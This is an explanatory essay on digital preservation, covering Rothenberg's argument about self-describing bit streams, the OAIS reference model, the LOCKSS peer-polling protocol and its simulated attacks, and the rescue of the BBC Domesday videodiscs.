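# Digital preservation and the loss of meaning when the bits survive

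## From stored bits to something a reader can understand

Digital preservation is the work of keeping digital material usable over long periods. Libraries, national archives, space agencies and research data centres do it for documents, photographs, measurements and software. Part of the work is protecting physical objects from damage, as with paper. The rest has no close counterpart in a paper archive, because nobody can read a disk by looking at it. A reader also needs a drive, an operating system, a program that handles the file's format, and the knowledge to make sense of the result. Any of these can disappear while the stored data stays unchanged.

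Jeff Rothenberg, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, described the problem in a 1995 article for *Scientific American*, which he later expanded as *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information* (Rothenberg, 1999). In the expanded version, he imagines his grandchildren exploring an attic in 2045 and finding a compact disc and a letter dated 1995. The letter explains that a document on the disc is the key to his fortune. They can read the letter immediately, but to read the document they need a drive that fits the disc and software that can interpret the bits.

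### The steps from disk to reader

The chain begins with a physical mark, such as a magnetised patch on a tape or a pit in a disc. Marks fade and materials crumble, which is called media decay. In the 1990s Rothenberg put the practical lifetime of a CD at 5 to 59 years, of digital tape at 2 to 30, and of a magnetic disk at 5 to 10. He thought the machines that read them would disappear sooner. He estimated that each kind of medium became obsolete in about five years, and so joked that digital information lasts "forever—or five years, whichever comes first." That estimate was far too pessimistic for the CD, as drives that read CDs are still on sale. Obsolescence is still a separate danger from decay, because a disc in perfect condition is useless to someone with no drive.

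A working drive turns the marks into bits, the 0s and 1s of the stored sequence. The danger at this stage is bit rot, in which faults in media, hardware or software change stored bits undetected. Archives check for it with a checksum (or hash), a short number computed from a file. A very crude checksum would add up the values of all the file's bytes, the small groups of bits in which computers store data. The archive records the number when the file arrives and computes it again later. If the two numbers differ, the file has changed. A checksum can't repair the file, so the archive also needs an undamaged copy. This checking and copying is called bit preservation, and it keeps the sequence unchanged whether or not anyone can interpret it.

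The file format comes next. It is the set of conventions that specifies which bits stand for letters, colours or the position of a heading. A format is obsolete when no available software can interpret files that use it. How often this happens is disputed. Suitable software turns the bits into something a person can see or hear, though footnotes may be missing or colours wrong.

In the last step, the reader interprets what the file contains. A table of figures may open perfectly and still be worthless because nobody recorded what was measured, where, or in which units. Archivists call this lost context. Most of the earlier problems are loud failures, such as a missing drive or a file that will not open, where the user knows that something is wrong. Lost context can cause a silent failure, where a reader who takes a column of Celsius temperatures for Fahrenheit gets a plausible but wrong answer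 and may never find out.

Rothenberg acknowledged that he knew of few documented cases of outright loss. In his most famous example, the United States census of 1960, the tapes became obsolete faster than anyone had expected, and some of the information on them was apparently unreadable. But staff copied most of it to newer media, and the raw returns survived on microfilm. He suggested that the shortage of cases might be misleading, because people rescue the records they recognise in time as important, while the importance of others may become clear only after they are unreadable. This is plausible, but it makes the size of the problem hard to measure. Rothenberg's stronger argument does not depend on how many records have been lost.

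### Why a bit stream cannot explain itself

Rothenberg's argument concerns the step from bits to format. He takes a run of eight bits, 00010101, and points out that it could represent almost anything. What it is depends on the rule that the reader brings to it:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| A whole number in binary | 21 |
| A letter, counting from A = 1 | U |
| A real number, with the point after the fourth digit | 1.3125 |
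| Eight answers, 0 for no and 1 for yes | no, no, no, yes, no, yes, no, yes |

The same bits could also be part of a sound or an image. A reader who knows that they stand for text still needs to know which character code they use. In ASCII, which most computers of the time used, the number 21 is a control signal rather than a letter.

Storing the rule for reading a file inside the file is not enough, even if every bit survives, because the reader must also know how to read the rule. Suppose the data consists of bytes of equal length and the author puts a "key" at the front, a number giving that length. Rothenberg's example begins 01111100000000101010. The author meant the first four bits, 0111, as the key. They equal 7, so the rest divides into groups of seven, and the first group is 1100000, or 96 as a whole number. A reader who assumes the key is five bits long reads 01111, or 15, and divides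 the rest into groups of fifteen. That reader's first group is 100000000101010, or 16,426.

The author could add a second key to give the length of the first, but the reader would then need a third key to give the length of the second, and so on without end. Character codes raise the same problem. To turn bytes into characters, the reader must know which code applies, and an identifier for the code, placed in the file, is itself a string of bits in some code. Rothenberg concludes that a bit stream cannot be fully self-describing, since a reader must interpret any description it contains. Something outside the data has to end the regress, such as the letter in the attic, which the grandchildren can read without a machine.

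People do decipher unknown files, and Rothenberg himself allows that trial and error could recover a simple text document. An investigator might try groups of six bits, then seven, then eight, and stop when English words appear. Recognizing those words requires a knowledge of English, which the file doesn't supply. The argument therefore rules out decipherment only by a reader with no relevant prior knowledge.

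Readers need a lot of outside knowledge to interpret most files. Compression alone can make a simple stream of bits hard to recognize. In one of Rothenberg's examples, a scheme replaces each run of identical bits with five bits. The first gives the repeated digit, and the other four give the number of repetitions. This shortens 42 bits to 20 without loss, but the result does not look like the original to anyone who does not know the scheme. Word-processing files contain layout codes, spreadsheets contain formulas, and many files contain pointers, which are numbers that show where another part of the file begins. Rothenberg compares such a file to a program, because the document comes into existence only when suitable software runs it.

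### Migration and emulation

Any remedy must include copying the bits onto fresh media, which archivists call refreshing, but this does not preserve the ability to interpret them. Rothenberg likens it to an illiterate monk copying a text in a lost language. To keep a file readable, an archive can convert it to work with new software or keep the old software running.

The first approach is migration, in which the archive converts data from an old format to a current one, and converts it again when that format ages. Current programs can then open the result, which is a large practical advantage, but conversions lose things, and successive conversions can lose more. Headings move or disappear. A spreadsheet converted to a plain table keeps its numbers but loses the formulas that connected them. Whether that is a loss of content depends on what a later reader wants, which the person doing the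 conversion has to guess. If the archive then discards the original, nobody can check what was lost.

Rothenberg's most extreme case is the Rosetta Stone, which carries one decree in three scripts. One of them is Greek, which let scholars decipher the two Egyptian ones. If its finders had translated all three versions into English and thrown the stone away, they would have kept three English versions of the decree but lost the correspondence between the scripts that made the stone valuable.

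Emulation leaves the file unchanged. The archive keeps the original software, including the operating system, and runs it on a program that imitates the original computer. In *Avoiding Technological Quicksand*, a longer study for American libraries, Rothenberg (1999) called this the only approach yet suggested that offered a true solution. He held that preserving a document means retaining its meaning, which requires the ability to recreate its original form and function, so that later users can see what its first readers saw and what they could infer from it. A transformation that is trivial to a casual reader may be disastrous for a historian or a lawyer. By the late 1990s, he could also point to hobbyists who were already writing emulators for obsolete game machines and early personal computers.

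Emulation runs into the same regress. Someone has to write the emulator, perhaps long after the last original machine has gone, and for that they need a description of the hardware. If the description is a digital file that only obsolete software can open, they must emulate one machine to learn how to emulate another. Rothenberg saw this and asked for descriptions in a simple text-based standard, which archivists would translate whenever the standard changed. Emulation leaves the document unchanged, but it still depends on someone keeping these descriptions readable.

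### How the OAIS standard handles the regress

Archivists share a vocabulary for these notes, which comes from the Reference Model for an Open Archival Information System (OAIS). This standard sets out concepts and responsibilities for archives without prescribing a particular design. It was written by the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a standards body of the world's space agencies, which have long had to keep measurements that nobody can take again. The current edition dates from December 2024. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published it in March 2025 as ISO 14721:2025, under the title *Space Data System Practices*, replacing the 2012 edition. "Open" means that the standard was developed in open forums and does not imply public access to an archive.

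The model centres on a formula, which CCSDS (2020) gives in a draft of the current edition as "Data interpreted using its Representation Information yields Information." Representation information is whatever a reader needs in order to turn stored data into something understandable. For a file of numbers that give positions on the Earth, it would include the definition of ASCII, the layout of the numbers in the file, and the fact that they are latitudes and longitudes in degrees. CCSDS calls the part about layout and data types "structure" and the part about what the values mean "semantic", and puts things that fit neither, such as software, in a third class. The semantic part does not depend on the format. A temperature means the same whether a program stores it as a scaled integer or as a floating-point number, so an archive that has documented a format thoroughly may have written down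 nothing about what the file means.

Representation information is usually data itself, so it needs representation information of its own. CCSDS gives the example of a table saved as comma-separated values, a plain-text format. The specification of that format refers to ASCII without reproducing the ASCII standard, so the archive must obtain that standard too, or at least keep track of whether it remains available elsewhere. If the archive holds the ASCII standard as a digital file, that file's format needs explaining too. The result is a branching network of documents that explain other documents.

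Every OAIS archive names a designated community, the readers for whom it promises to keep its holdings understandable, and works out their "knowledge base", or what they already know. The archive adds explanations to the network until it reaches ones these readers can follow unaided, and then it may stop. Readers of English need no dictionary for an English text, but for anyone else the archive would have to supply a dictionary and a grammar in a form they could understand. In the limiting case, the representation information is only a statement that this community currently needs none.

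This generalizes the problem of Rothenberg's letter. He could end his regress with a sheet of paper only because he assumed English would remain intelligible for hundreds of years. In OAIS, such an assumption is part of the archive's stated responsibilities, and the archive must check whether it still holds. Specialists tend not to define terms they all know. In the superseded edition, CCSDS (2012) warned that archives with expert readers run a particular risk, because "jargon and apparently widely understood terms may be short-lived".

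When the community's knowledge changes, the archive has to add to the network or revise it. Staff monitor the readers, propose new explanatory material and create a new version of the stored package that includes it. Even if the original bits stay the same, CCSDS treats the content information as changed, because its model defines content as the data together with whatever makes the data understandable. Checksums belong to a separate category, "fixity information", which documents that nobody has altered the data without a record. An archive could therefore pass every fixity check while holding data its readers can't understand.

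The current edition is meant to make understanding easier to test. According to ISO, it introduces "preservation objectives", which are specific things a reader should be able to do with the material, and a "preservation watch" function that collects information about changes in the archive's environment. These help with current readers, but an archive cannot test whether readers a century from now will understand the material. CCSDS therefore advises collecting explanations when the material arrives, including ones that everybody currently finds obvious, because rediscovering them later will probably cost more.

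The standard is more wary of relying on software than Rothenberg is. CCSDS warns archives against treating a working program as a substitute for documentation, because it considers working software harder to preserve than a description. Rothenberg argues, in effect, that a complex document has no adequate description apart from the program itself. Each is right about some material. A table of temperatures can be preserved well as numbers with a clear account of what they are, but an interactive work is mostly behaviour, and a description would leave out most of what a user came for. CCSDS grants that organisations that want to keep the look and feel of a work may need to preserve its software.

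### Encoding, interpreter and reference

Three terms help distinguish these problems. The encoding is the exact sequence of bits or symbols in which something is stored. The interpreter is whatever program, machine, reader or AI model turns an encoding into something usable. The reference is what the stored words or symbols point to in the world.

Suppose someone leaves a note on the kitchen table: "Give the spare key to the neighbour at number 12 on 3/4." The encoding is the string of letters and figures, and a photocopy preserves it completely. The interpreter is whoever picks the note up. A British reader will hand over the key on 3 April and an American reader on 4 March. The reference includes the person at number 12. If that neighbour moves away and the note stays on the table, a reader who understands every word as the writer did will give the key to a stranger. A reader who knows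 no English would at least notice the difficulty and ask for help, but someone who misreads the date or gives the key to the wrong person has no reason to suspect a mistake.

Better documentation would help. If the writer had spelled out the month and added the neighbour's name, a careful reader would discover that the person at the door was not the neighbour the writer meant. Representation information can record what a word referred to at the time of writing, but it can't prevent later changes, such as the neighbour moving away.

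A goal that people write down for others to carry out later, in a charter, a law or an instruction to a machine, also has an encoding, an interpreter and a reference. Error correction is a good tool for preserving the encoding. It stores extra bits with a message so that a machine can detect and reverse damage, and with enough copies and regular repair it can keep a text unchanged for a very long time. The researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a much stronger claim, arguing that advanced AI could preserve values for millions of years. The dispute is over whether a fixed encoding also ensures that a later interpreter would understand the words as the first one did, and that the words would still refer to the same things after the world had changed.

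## LOCKSS: libraries that compare their copies and repair the damaged ones

Preserving bits would be fairly easy if disks always reported their errors. But disks sometimes return the wrong data without reporting an error, which engineers call silent corruption. In the 2000s, two large organisations tried to measure how often this happens.

### How often stored data changes

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, expected its new collider to produce 15,000 terabytes of data in its first year. StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007) explained that errors in the data could invalidate the physicists' results. Kelemen (2007), a member of CERN's staff, acknowledged in his talk *Silent Corruptions* that corruption had already happened there. He quoted specifications that allowed one bit error in about 12.4 terabytes for a desktop disk and one in about 124 terabytes for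 an enterprise disk. At those rates, reading the year's data once would produce about 1,200 errors from desktop disks or 120 from enterprise disks.

These figures cover only the disk, and data can also change in memory or on the way to storage. CERN therefore used a program called fsprobe, which wrote a known pattern of bits, read it back and raised an alert if the result differed. It ran continuously in the background without slowing other work much. Because fsprobe checked only its own test data, it could help estimate how common corruption was but not identify which of the physicists' files had changed.

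*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack*, a 2008 study by Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, had the advantage of drawing on checks of customers' real data. It examined logs from 1.53 million disks in NetApp storage systems, covering 41 months from January 2004. These systems keep a checksum beside every four-kilobyte block and check the block against it on every read. They also read through their disks in the background, about once every two weeks on average, to find damage in blocks that no user has requested.

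The logs recorded about 400,000 mismatches between a block and its checksum, all from 3,855 disks, or about one disk in 400. The median affected disk had three bad blocks, but the worst had 33,000. Cheaper "nearline" disks were affected much more often than enterprise disks (0.86% against 0.065%). Systems found about 8% of the mismatches while rebuilding the contents of a failed disk, a process that depends on the remaining disks being correct.

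Much of this has little to do with ageing media. A disk runs hundreds of thousands of lines of its own code, and a bug there can make it write a block in the wrong place or report success for a write it never made. In the second case, the old block stays in place with its old checksum, which still matches. NetApp's systems therefore also record each block's file and its position in that file, which catches some errors that a checksum misses.

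Whole-disk failures are much more common than silent corruption, and the figures are more recent. The cloud storage company Backblaze (2026) reported an annual failure rate of 1.36% across 344,196 drives for 2025, or roughly 4,700 failed drives. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) covers 354,415 of the company's drives. A drive failure is usually obvious, and these statistics do not count silently altered blocks. The NetApp rates do, but they describe disks shipped from 2004 onwards and may not hold for current ones.

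### Journals that libraries no longer owned

LOCKSS, short for "Lots Of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", began at Stanford University in 1998, when academic journals were moving to the web. Libraries owned the printed journals they subscribed to and kept them if the publisher closed, but with a web subscription they were renting access to the publisher's copy, with no guarantee that their readers could still see the articles in twenty years.

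*Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes LOCKSS as modeled on what librarians already did with paper. Many libraries hold the same volume, and they lend or copy it when another library needs it. In LOCKSS, each library runs an inexpensive computer that collects the journals it subscribes to from the publishers' websites. When a publisher's page is unavailable, readers get the library's copy at the same web address. About 50 libraries had been testing the system since 1999.

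The computers had to be cheap because library budgets are small. In 2003, a machine costing under $1,000 could hold about 210 years of the largest journal the team had found. Cheap disks fail, so the design assumes that any copy may be damaged at any time.

Copyright was another constraint, since American law required the publishers' permission to preserve their material. Publishers were more willing to let each subscribing library keep a copy for its own readers than to let a central archive republish everything. This produces far more copies than safety requires, but Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues (2005), in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, call the decision to "trade extra replicas for fewer lawyers" an easy one.

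LOCKSS relies mainly on comparing the libraries' copies because checksums alone would leave two problems. A matching checksum does not show that the library collected the right file, and publishers supplied neither signatures nor lists of the files in an issue. The list of checksums is also stored on an unreliable disk, and an intruder who can alter the article may be able to alter the list too. Later versions of LOCKSS also use a local checksum as an extra check.

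### One poll, step by step

The LOCKSS team calls each comparison a poll. Every machine holds a poll about every three months on each "archival unit" in its collection, which is normally a year's run of one journal. In the 2003 design, a poll works as follows:

1. The machine that is checking its copy, the poller, picks other machines at random from a list of those it has recently encountered. It invites 20 and needs valid votes from at least 10.
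2. The poller and the voters exchange fresh random numbers, so that the calculation in this poll differs from the calculation in any earlier one.
3. Each voter computes a hash of the random number together with its own copy of the journal. It sends the result to the poller as its vote.
4. The poller does the same calculation with its own copy and counts how many votes match.
5. If all the voters match, or all but three at most, the poller accepts its copy. If no more than three match, it treats its copy as damaged and fetches a replacement from a voter that disagreed. Any result in between raises an alarm, and a person has to investigate.

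For example, suppose the journal consists of the three numbers 4, 7 and 2. A toy hash starts with the random number, then for each number in the journal multiplies the running total by 3 and adds that number. The hash is the last two digits of the final total. If the random number is 5, the running total goes 19, 64, 194, and the hash is 94.

The poller's copy has decayed to 4, 6, 2, which gives a hash of 91. Twelve machines vote. Eleven have good copies and send 94, while the twelfth has a damaged copy of its own, 4, 1, 2, and sends 76. With twelve votes, the rules are:

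| Votes that match the poller | What the poller does |
|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | Accepts its copy |
| 4 to 8 | Raises an alarm |
| 0 to 3 | Looks for a repair |

No vote matches 91, so the poller asks a randomly chosen voter for a repair. Suppose it picks the voter with the damaged copy and receives 4, 1, 2. The poller recounts the votes with this copy, finds only one match, and tries another voter. That voter sends 4, 7, 2, which matches eleven of the twelve votes, so the poller accepts the copy. The machine that sent 76 can find the damage to its copy when it next calls a poll.

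If the next poll uses the random number 8, the correct answer is 75. A voter that reused its earlier answer of 94 would be wrong, so each voter has to read its disk again. In this toy version someone could calculate the new answer from the old one, but a real cryptographic hash prevents that. CLOCKSS, a related archive, has documented a version in which the voter adds a second random number of its own and sends a separate hash for each file, so the poller can see which file is damaged.

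The wide middle range in the table is meant to detect attacks. Random faults damage different copies in different ways, so a decayed copy differs from almost every other copy and a good one matches almost all of them. A close result suggests that several machines hold the *same* wrong version, which bit rot would almost never cause. A simple majority rule would let the larger side overwrite the smaller one without anybody noticing.

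A voter sends a repair only to a machine that has shown, in an earlier poll, that it once held the same content. Otherwise, anyone could obtain a paid journal by claiming to have a damaged copy. The poller also checks that the repair matches the vote of the machine that supplied it.

CLOCKSS demonstrated the process for auditors on five machines with artificial content. The test software damaged one file on the poller, so it no longer matched the copies on the four voters. After a repair, all five copies matched. In a sample of more than 40,000 completed polls on CLOCKSS's real collection, the overwhelming majority ended in complete agreement. CLOCKSS thought most of the others involved machines still collecting the material.

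### Why LOCKSS is slow and keeps no lasting secrets

The protocol is more elaborate than bit rot alone would require because the LOCKSS team also wanted to protect journals from people who might spend years trying to change or suppress their contents. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* describes deliberate and accidental human actions as the greatest threats to digital information.

LOCKSS relies on many independent owners partly because a mistaken or malicious administrator at one library can destroy that library's copy but has no control over the others. It also keeps no central list of correct checksums, since anyone who altered that list could make every good copy appear damaged.

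The designers also avoided long-term secrets, such as a private key for signing articles, because a key would have to stay both available and secret for decades. Archives keep data available by copying it widely and checking the copies, which they cannot do with a secret. LOCKSS machines therefore create encryption keys for a single poll and then discard them. But this leaves a machine with no lasting way to prove its identity, so an attacker can easily create thousands of false identities.

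The protocol requires computation that serves only to increase the work needed to use false identities. For a unit that takes 120 seconds to hash, a voter spends 600 seconds producing its vote. The poller spends 1,040 seconds on each voter, or about six hours on a poll with 20 voters. A newcomer must also cast a correct vote that isn't counted before it can cast votes that are. Machines that stop participating soon drop off the other machines' lists, so an attacker has to keep doing this work for each identity.

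LOCKSS can tolerate a six-hour check, which most computer systems would treat as a fault, because readers use their own library's copy directly and don't wait for the result. The slowness also limits how quickly an attack can spread. An attacker can corrupt a library's copy through the protocol only when that library calls a poll, and each machine sets its own schedule, so even a thousand times more computing power does not make the next poll come sooner. But slow polling delays honest repairs too, and Giuli and colleagues note that a machine may need several poll intervals to recover from a catastrophic disk failure.

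After a successful poll, the poller removes from its list the voters that decided the result and adds new ones. Some of the new voters are machines that other voters have nominated, and a few come from a list of "friends", institutions that the library's staff know. An attacker's machines can nominate one another but cannot add themselves to the friends list.

The 2005 version of the protocol limited invitations more strictly. For each archival unit, a machine considers about one invitation a day from unfamiliar machines and from machines that have received more votes than they have given. It also discards 90% of invitations from unfamiliar machines at random. This could exclude honest newcomers, so established machines may introduce others, which then bypass the limit.

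### Simulated attacks

A real test of such a design would take fifty years, so Maniatis and colleagues simulated attacks on it. In the main 2003 simulation, an attacker exploits a software flaw to instantly take over some of the 1,000 machines, then tries to replace a journal with a false version without raising an alarm. The attacker has unlimited computing power, unlimited identities and full knowledge of the protocol's settings.

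The attacker first waits for up to 20 simulated years, while the captured machines vote correctly but nominate one another, gradually filling more places on the other machines' lists. Once the attack begins, the captured machines send the false version only in polls where they have enough votes to win without raising an alarm, which means at least nine in a poll of twelve. In all other polls they continue to vote correctly.

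The researchers counted the damage as irrecoverable once the attacker had spoiled more than half of all copies. An attacker that started with 34% of the machines or fewer never reached that point. One that started with between 35% and 40% reached it in at most 12% of the runs. These results assume that a tenth of each list is refreshed from friends. When the researchers reduced this share to 4%, irrecoverable damage became possible once the attacker started with more than about 23% of the machines.

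When the attacker controlled 34% of the copies at the start, the attack increased a reader's chance of seeing a false copy by only 2.7 percentage points beyond that 34%, so readers still faced a substantial risk. The protocol stopped the damage from spreading but did not prevent the initial takeover. The researchers acknowledged that they had not shown that their attacker used the best available strategy, and they did not simulate an attacker who impersonates honest machines during a poll.

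Alarms are useful only if they are rare enough for librarians to take them seriously. In a simulation with no attacker and random damage to each machine once every five years, some machine in the network raised a false alarm about every 44 days, or about once every 120 years for any one library. The assumed damage rate was much higher than the real one. In over 200 machine-years of testing, the team had seen only one machine whose errors affected polls. In an earlier draft of the paper, Maniatis, Roussopoulos and colleagues simulated an attacker who wanted only to cause false alarms. With a few captured machines, the attacker took about six months to cause the first.

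A more serious weakness of the 2003 protocol was that about 50 hostile machines could keep a network of 1,000 so busy with pointless polls that it could not check its own copies. Ordinary bit rot would then damage them. Giuli and colleagues redesigned the protocol to resist this attack. Their version collects votes one by one over the whole interval between polls, so it doesn't need enough voters to be free at the same time, as the older one did.

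They tested the new version on 100 simulated machines over two years. Each machine held up to 600 archival units, and the researchers deliberately set the rate of disk damage high. The results for the largest collections were:

| Attack | Damaged copies per 10,000, on average |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 |
| Worthless invitations to every machine for two years | 5.9 |
| Continuous polls from an attacker who follows all the rules | 6.2 |
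| Every machine repeatedly cut off from the others for 180 days | 35 |

The attacker who followed the rules made the honest machines do about two and a half times as much work for each successful poll, but had to do about as much computing as all of them together. Cutting the network connections was far more effective, but even then about 99.65% of the copies were good on average. An attack of that length and extent would also be hard to miss. The attackers in these simulations never voted in honest machines' polls, so the results do not show what would happen if someone blocked repairs and spread a false version at the same time.

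### When copies fail together

More copies help a great deal, but only if they fail independently. Suppose four copies each have a 1-in-10 chance of being lost. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. But if a single event with a 1-in-100 chance would destroy all four, the risk is about 1 in 100. Adding a fifth copy exposed to the same event would hardly reduce that risk.

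In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues estimated the risk of losing data kept as two copies on disks of the mid-2000s. If nobody checked for silent faults, the chance of losing the data within 50 years was 79%. Checking three times a year reduced it to 0.8%. When they assumed that a first fault made a second one ten times as likely, the risk rose to 7.8%, even with the same checks. They considered that assumption conservative, since the real effect could be several orders of magnitude larger. The percentages depend on a simplified model, but they show that regular checking can be much less effective when faults share a cause.

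Physical causes are the easiest to recognise. Baker and colleagues cite a study of 368 disks at the University of California, Berkeley, in which one power cut accounted for 22% of all machine restarts in six months. After the attacks of September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, a second centre across the river took over. But staff could not reach it through the chaos in the streets, and eventually it could no longer run unattended.

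Shared software is harder to avoid. A single bug or security flaw may affect every copy at once. The 2003 simulations assumed that libraries would run several independently written versions of the LOCKSS software, so that a flaw in one would expose only some of the machines. In practice, the software comes from a single program at Stanford. The simulated network is therefore less comparable to a real one, because a flaw in the shared code could give an attacker control of well over a third of the machines.

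A single administrator with access to all the copies is a similar danger, since one mistaken command can delete them all. A single owner is also a risk, even if the administrators are careful. Baker and colleagues describe a customer of the photo service Ofoto who lost all her pictures because she had not bought anything within the required period. The company had sent warnings, but to an old email address. Its policy applied to every copy it held, so keeping more copies would not have saved her pictures.

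The LOCKSS designers also avoided central control because a lawsuit against one organisation could affect everything it held. When many libraries own copies, an opponent would have to pursue each library separately. Distributed ownership gives less protection against a change in copyright law, which would affect every American library at once.

Baker and colleagues regard loss of funding as the biggest threat. A book can survive years of neglect on a shelf, but stored data needs electricity, replacement disks and staff. LOCKSS spreads the cost of the machines among the libraries, so one library's budget cut need not affect the rest. Developing the software is a shared cost, however, and has depended partly on grants from the Andrew W. Mellon Foundation.

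### LOCKSS and CLOCKSS today

Stanford University Libraries still develops LOCKSS. According to LOCKSS, the current version, 2.x, is a rewrite that divides one large program into separate components. It runs on more kinds of Linux systems than its predecessor and stores material in WARC, a format that other web archives also use. The rewrite did not change the protocol for polls and repairs, so machines running the old and new software can work in the same network. Mixing them gives the network some protection against a bug in one version, but none against a flaw in the shared protocol.

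CLOCKSS, or Controlled LOCKSS, uses the same software in a closed network. It had 12 machines in about 2014, when it described its operations for auditors. Each machine checked its copy of a given archival unit about every 100 days, so the network checked one of the 12 copies about every eight days. The machines identify one another with digital certificates, so CLOCKSS leaves out the defences against false identities. This makes the system simpler, but it relies on keys that last longer than a single poll, which the designers of the open network had tried to avoid.

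### Identical copies that nobody can read

A poll, like a checksum, can pass a file that nobody can interpret. If twelve libraries hold the same encrypted article and everyone has lost the key, all the hashes match and the poller accepts its copy.

Baker and colleagues suggest that archives could also regularly check their collections for formats in danger and migrate the files in time. Comparing hashes would not help with this, because someone has to know which programs are disappearing.

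They also describe a large computer company that closed a research laboratory and had its projects copied to tape and sent to another laboratory. Few people knew about the tapes, and nobody documented what was on them. When researchers later wanted some of the data, nobody could tell which tape held it, and there was too much material to reconstruct an index. LOCKSS polls would not have detected this problem, because they only check whether the libraries' copies match.

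## The BBC Domesday discs: sound discs that few machines could play

The two videodiscs that the BBC published in November 1986 had the opposite problem to the undocumented laboratory tapes. People knew what was on the discs, which were in good condition, but within sixteen years hardly anyone had a machine that could play them.

In 1983, Peter Armstrong, a BBC television producer, had the idea of making a modern Domesday Book that schools would help to write. The original, William the Conqueror's survey of England, would be 900 years old in 1986. About a million people took part. The Community Disc divides the United Kingdom into more than 24,000 blocks, each four kilometres by three, with up to three photographs and 20 small screens of text per block. Contributors chose their own subjects. For the block that contains York Minster, they sent pictures of a woman ironing, a row of terraced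 houses and a street. The National Disc holds the 1981 census and other statistics, press articles, news film, photographs and "surrogate walks", in which the user explores a place step by step.

The designers chose videodiscs because they had so many pictures to store. Andy Finney, who helped to specify the equipment, explains on his website (ATSF, *The BBC Domesday Project*) that a colour picture would have taken up about 300 kilobytes on a CD-ROM, so the disc could have held only 2,200. McKie and Thorpe (2002), in *Digital Domesday Book lasts 15 years not 1000*, counted 50,000 pictures and 25,000 maps, enough to fill about 34 CD-ROMs. A videodisc could store each picture as a single frame of analogue television. Philips, which made the players, put digital data in the space that an ordinary videodisc used for sound, which gave each side more than 300 megabytes for text, statistics and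 software. Philips called the format LV-ROM.

The text and statistics are identical on every disc that a machine can read correctly, but the pictures are analogue, so their quality depends on the player and the condition of the disc.

### What a reader needed at the same time

The disc worked only as part of a system, and most of the other parts were unusual:

- **The player**, a Philips VP415. An ordinary videodisc player could at best show tens of thousands of pictures without the text or the index.
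- **The computer**, a BBC Master with a second processor. Some schools used a Research Machines computer instead, with its own version of the software. Without one or the other, nothing could run the program.
- **A SCSI card**, which connected the two. Without it, the data on the disc could not reach the computer.
- **A chip containing the Videodisc Filing System**, which made the player look to the computer like a large read-only floppy disk. Without it, the computer could not find the files.
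- **The retrieval program**, which came on the disc. Its code ran on a virtual machine, an imaginary computer that software imitates on a real one. Without this program, nothing linked a place on the map to its text and photographs.
- **Mixing circuits inside the player**, which synchronised the analogue picture with the computer's graphics and laid one over the other. Without them, the user could not see menus or statistics on top of a map.

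The whole set cost around £5,000, as much as a small family car and more than twice what the project team had expected. By the time it went on sale, the government had stopped subsidising hardware for schools. Few schools bought one, so there were few machines to take spare parts from later. The failure was at least easy to notice, because anyone with a disc but no player would know they had not read it.

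### CAMiLEON: imitating the computer and the player

CAMiLEON, a research project at the universities of Leeds and Michigan, tested emulation, the strategy Rothenberg had recommended. Its researchers chose the Domesday discs because they were a hard case. They connected a surviving player to a modern computer, copied the data files and captured the pictures as uncompressed images, which took up about 70 gigabytes per disc side.

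They then adapted BeebEm, a free program that emulates the BBC computer, adding emulation of the second processor, the SCSI connection and the player. When the 1986 program requested a frame from the player, the emulator supplied the stored image. The researchers did not have to work out how the BBC had organised its data, because the original program still interpreted it.

CAMiLEON demonstrated the emulator in Leeds on 2 December 2002. It was incomplete, but according to ATSF it ran much of the three interactive sides, including the translucent overlays that showed statistics on a map. CAMiLEON planned to deposit the emulator and the copied discs at the Public Record Office, now part of the National Archives, according to innovations-report's *CAMiLEON*.

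The public never got to use the emulator. In *BBC Domesday Reloaded needs emulation to finish the job*, a 2011 Open Planets Foundation blog post, project manager Paul Wheatley called it a "slightly clunky prototype". The funders had paid for a test of emulation, and the team struggled to find money to make the prototype robust. Wheatley also acknowledged that an emulator custom-built for one work did little to support the project's claim that general emulators could serve many works.

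### The National Archives: new software and the original tapes

The second rescue began in February 2002, when the broadcaster Loyd Grossman used the discs as a warning at the launch of the Digital Preservation Coalition. Jeffrey Darlington of the National Archives went back to his office and found that the system the BBC had presented to the Keeper of Public Records in 1986 still worked. Darlington, Finney and the programmer Adrian Pearce describe what followed in *Domesday Redux*, published in Ariadne in July 2003.

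Pearce had already started. His wife had led a team of trainee teachers that collected material for the project, and she wanted her current students to see it. The University of Brighton had a complete system in storage, also in working order. Pearce connected it to a PC through a serial port and copied the files from the Community Disc. Some files took more than 50 hours to copy, and the strain broke the computer's main circuit board, which he replaced.

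He had no technical documentation for the 300 megabytes he obtained. He read the data as raw numerical codes, guessed at its structure with the help of programming books from the 1980s, and checked his guesses against his knowledge of how the original system behaved. Two of the puzzles could easily have caused silent failures:

- The disc uses British, Irish and French map grids. Some British and Irish references look the same but mean different places, so a program that assumed the wrong grid could attach a village's text to the wrong part of the map.
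- The search index stores shortened forms of words. Its rules reduce both "house" and "houses" to "hous", so a search for the full word would find nothing. Martin Porter, who had devised the rules and designed the BBC's search system around them, had recently published them as a program in a modern language, and Pearce used that.

The Windows version took him sixteen months.

Meanwhile, Finney looked for the videotapes Philips had used to make the discs. Armstrong had kept three of the four at home, and a safety copy of the fourth was in a BBC vault. Nobody had played them for almost 17 years. In January 2003 BBC engineers copied them, using a decoder that its designers had reprogrammed for single frames. Three tapes were perfect and one was slightly damaged. The engineers put the results on Digital Betacam, a broadcast tape format, with one set for the BBC and one for the National Archives.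 All the still pictures take up about 200 gigabytes when saved as individual files without loss.

By the summer of 2003, visitors to the National Archives at Kew could use Pearce's program with pictures from the tapes.

### What each method kept

| | CAMiLEON's emulator | The version at Kew |
|---|---|---|
| Text and data | Original files from both discs | Community Disc only, decoded for a new program |
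| Pictures | Captured from the videodiscs, with their speckles | Clearer images from the master tapes |
| Behaviour | The 1986 program, including its overlays | A new program with a new search function |
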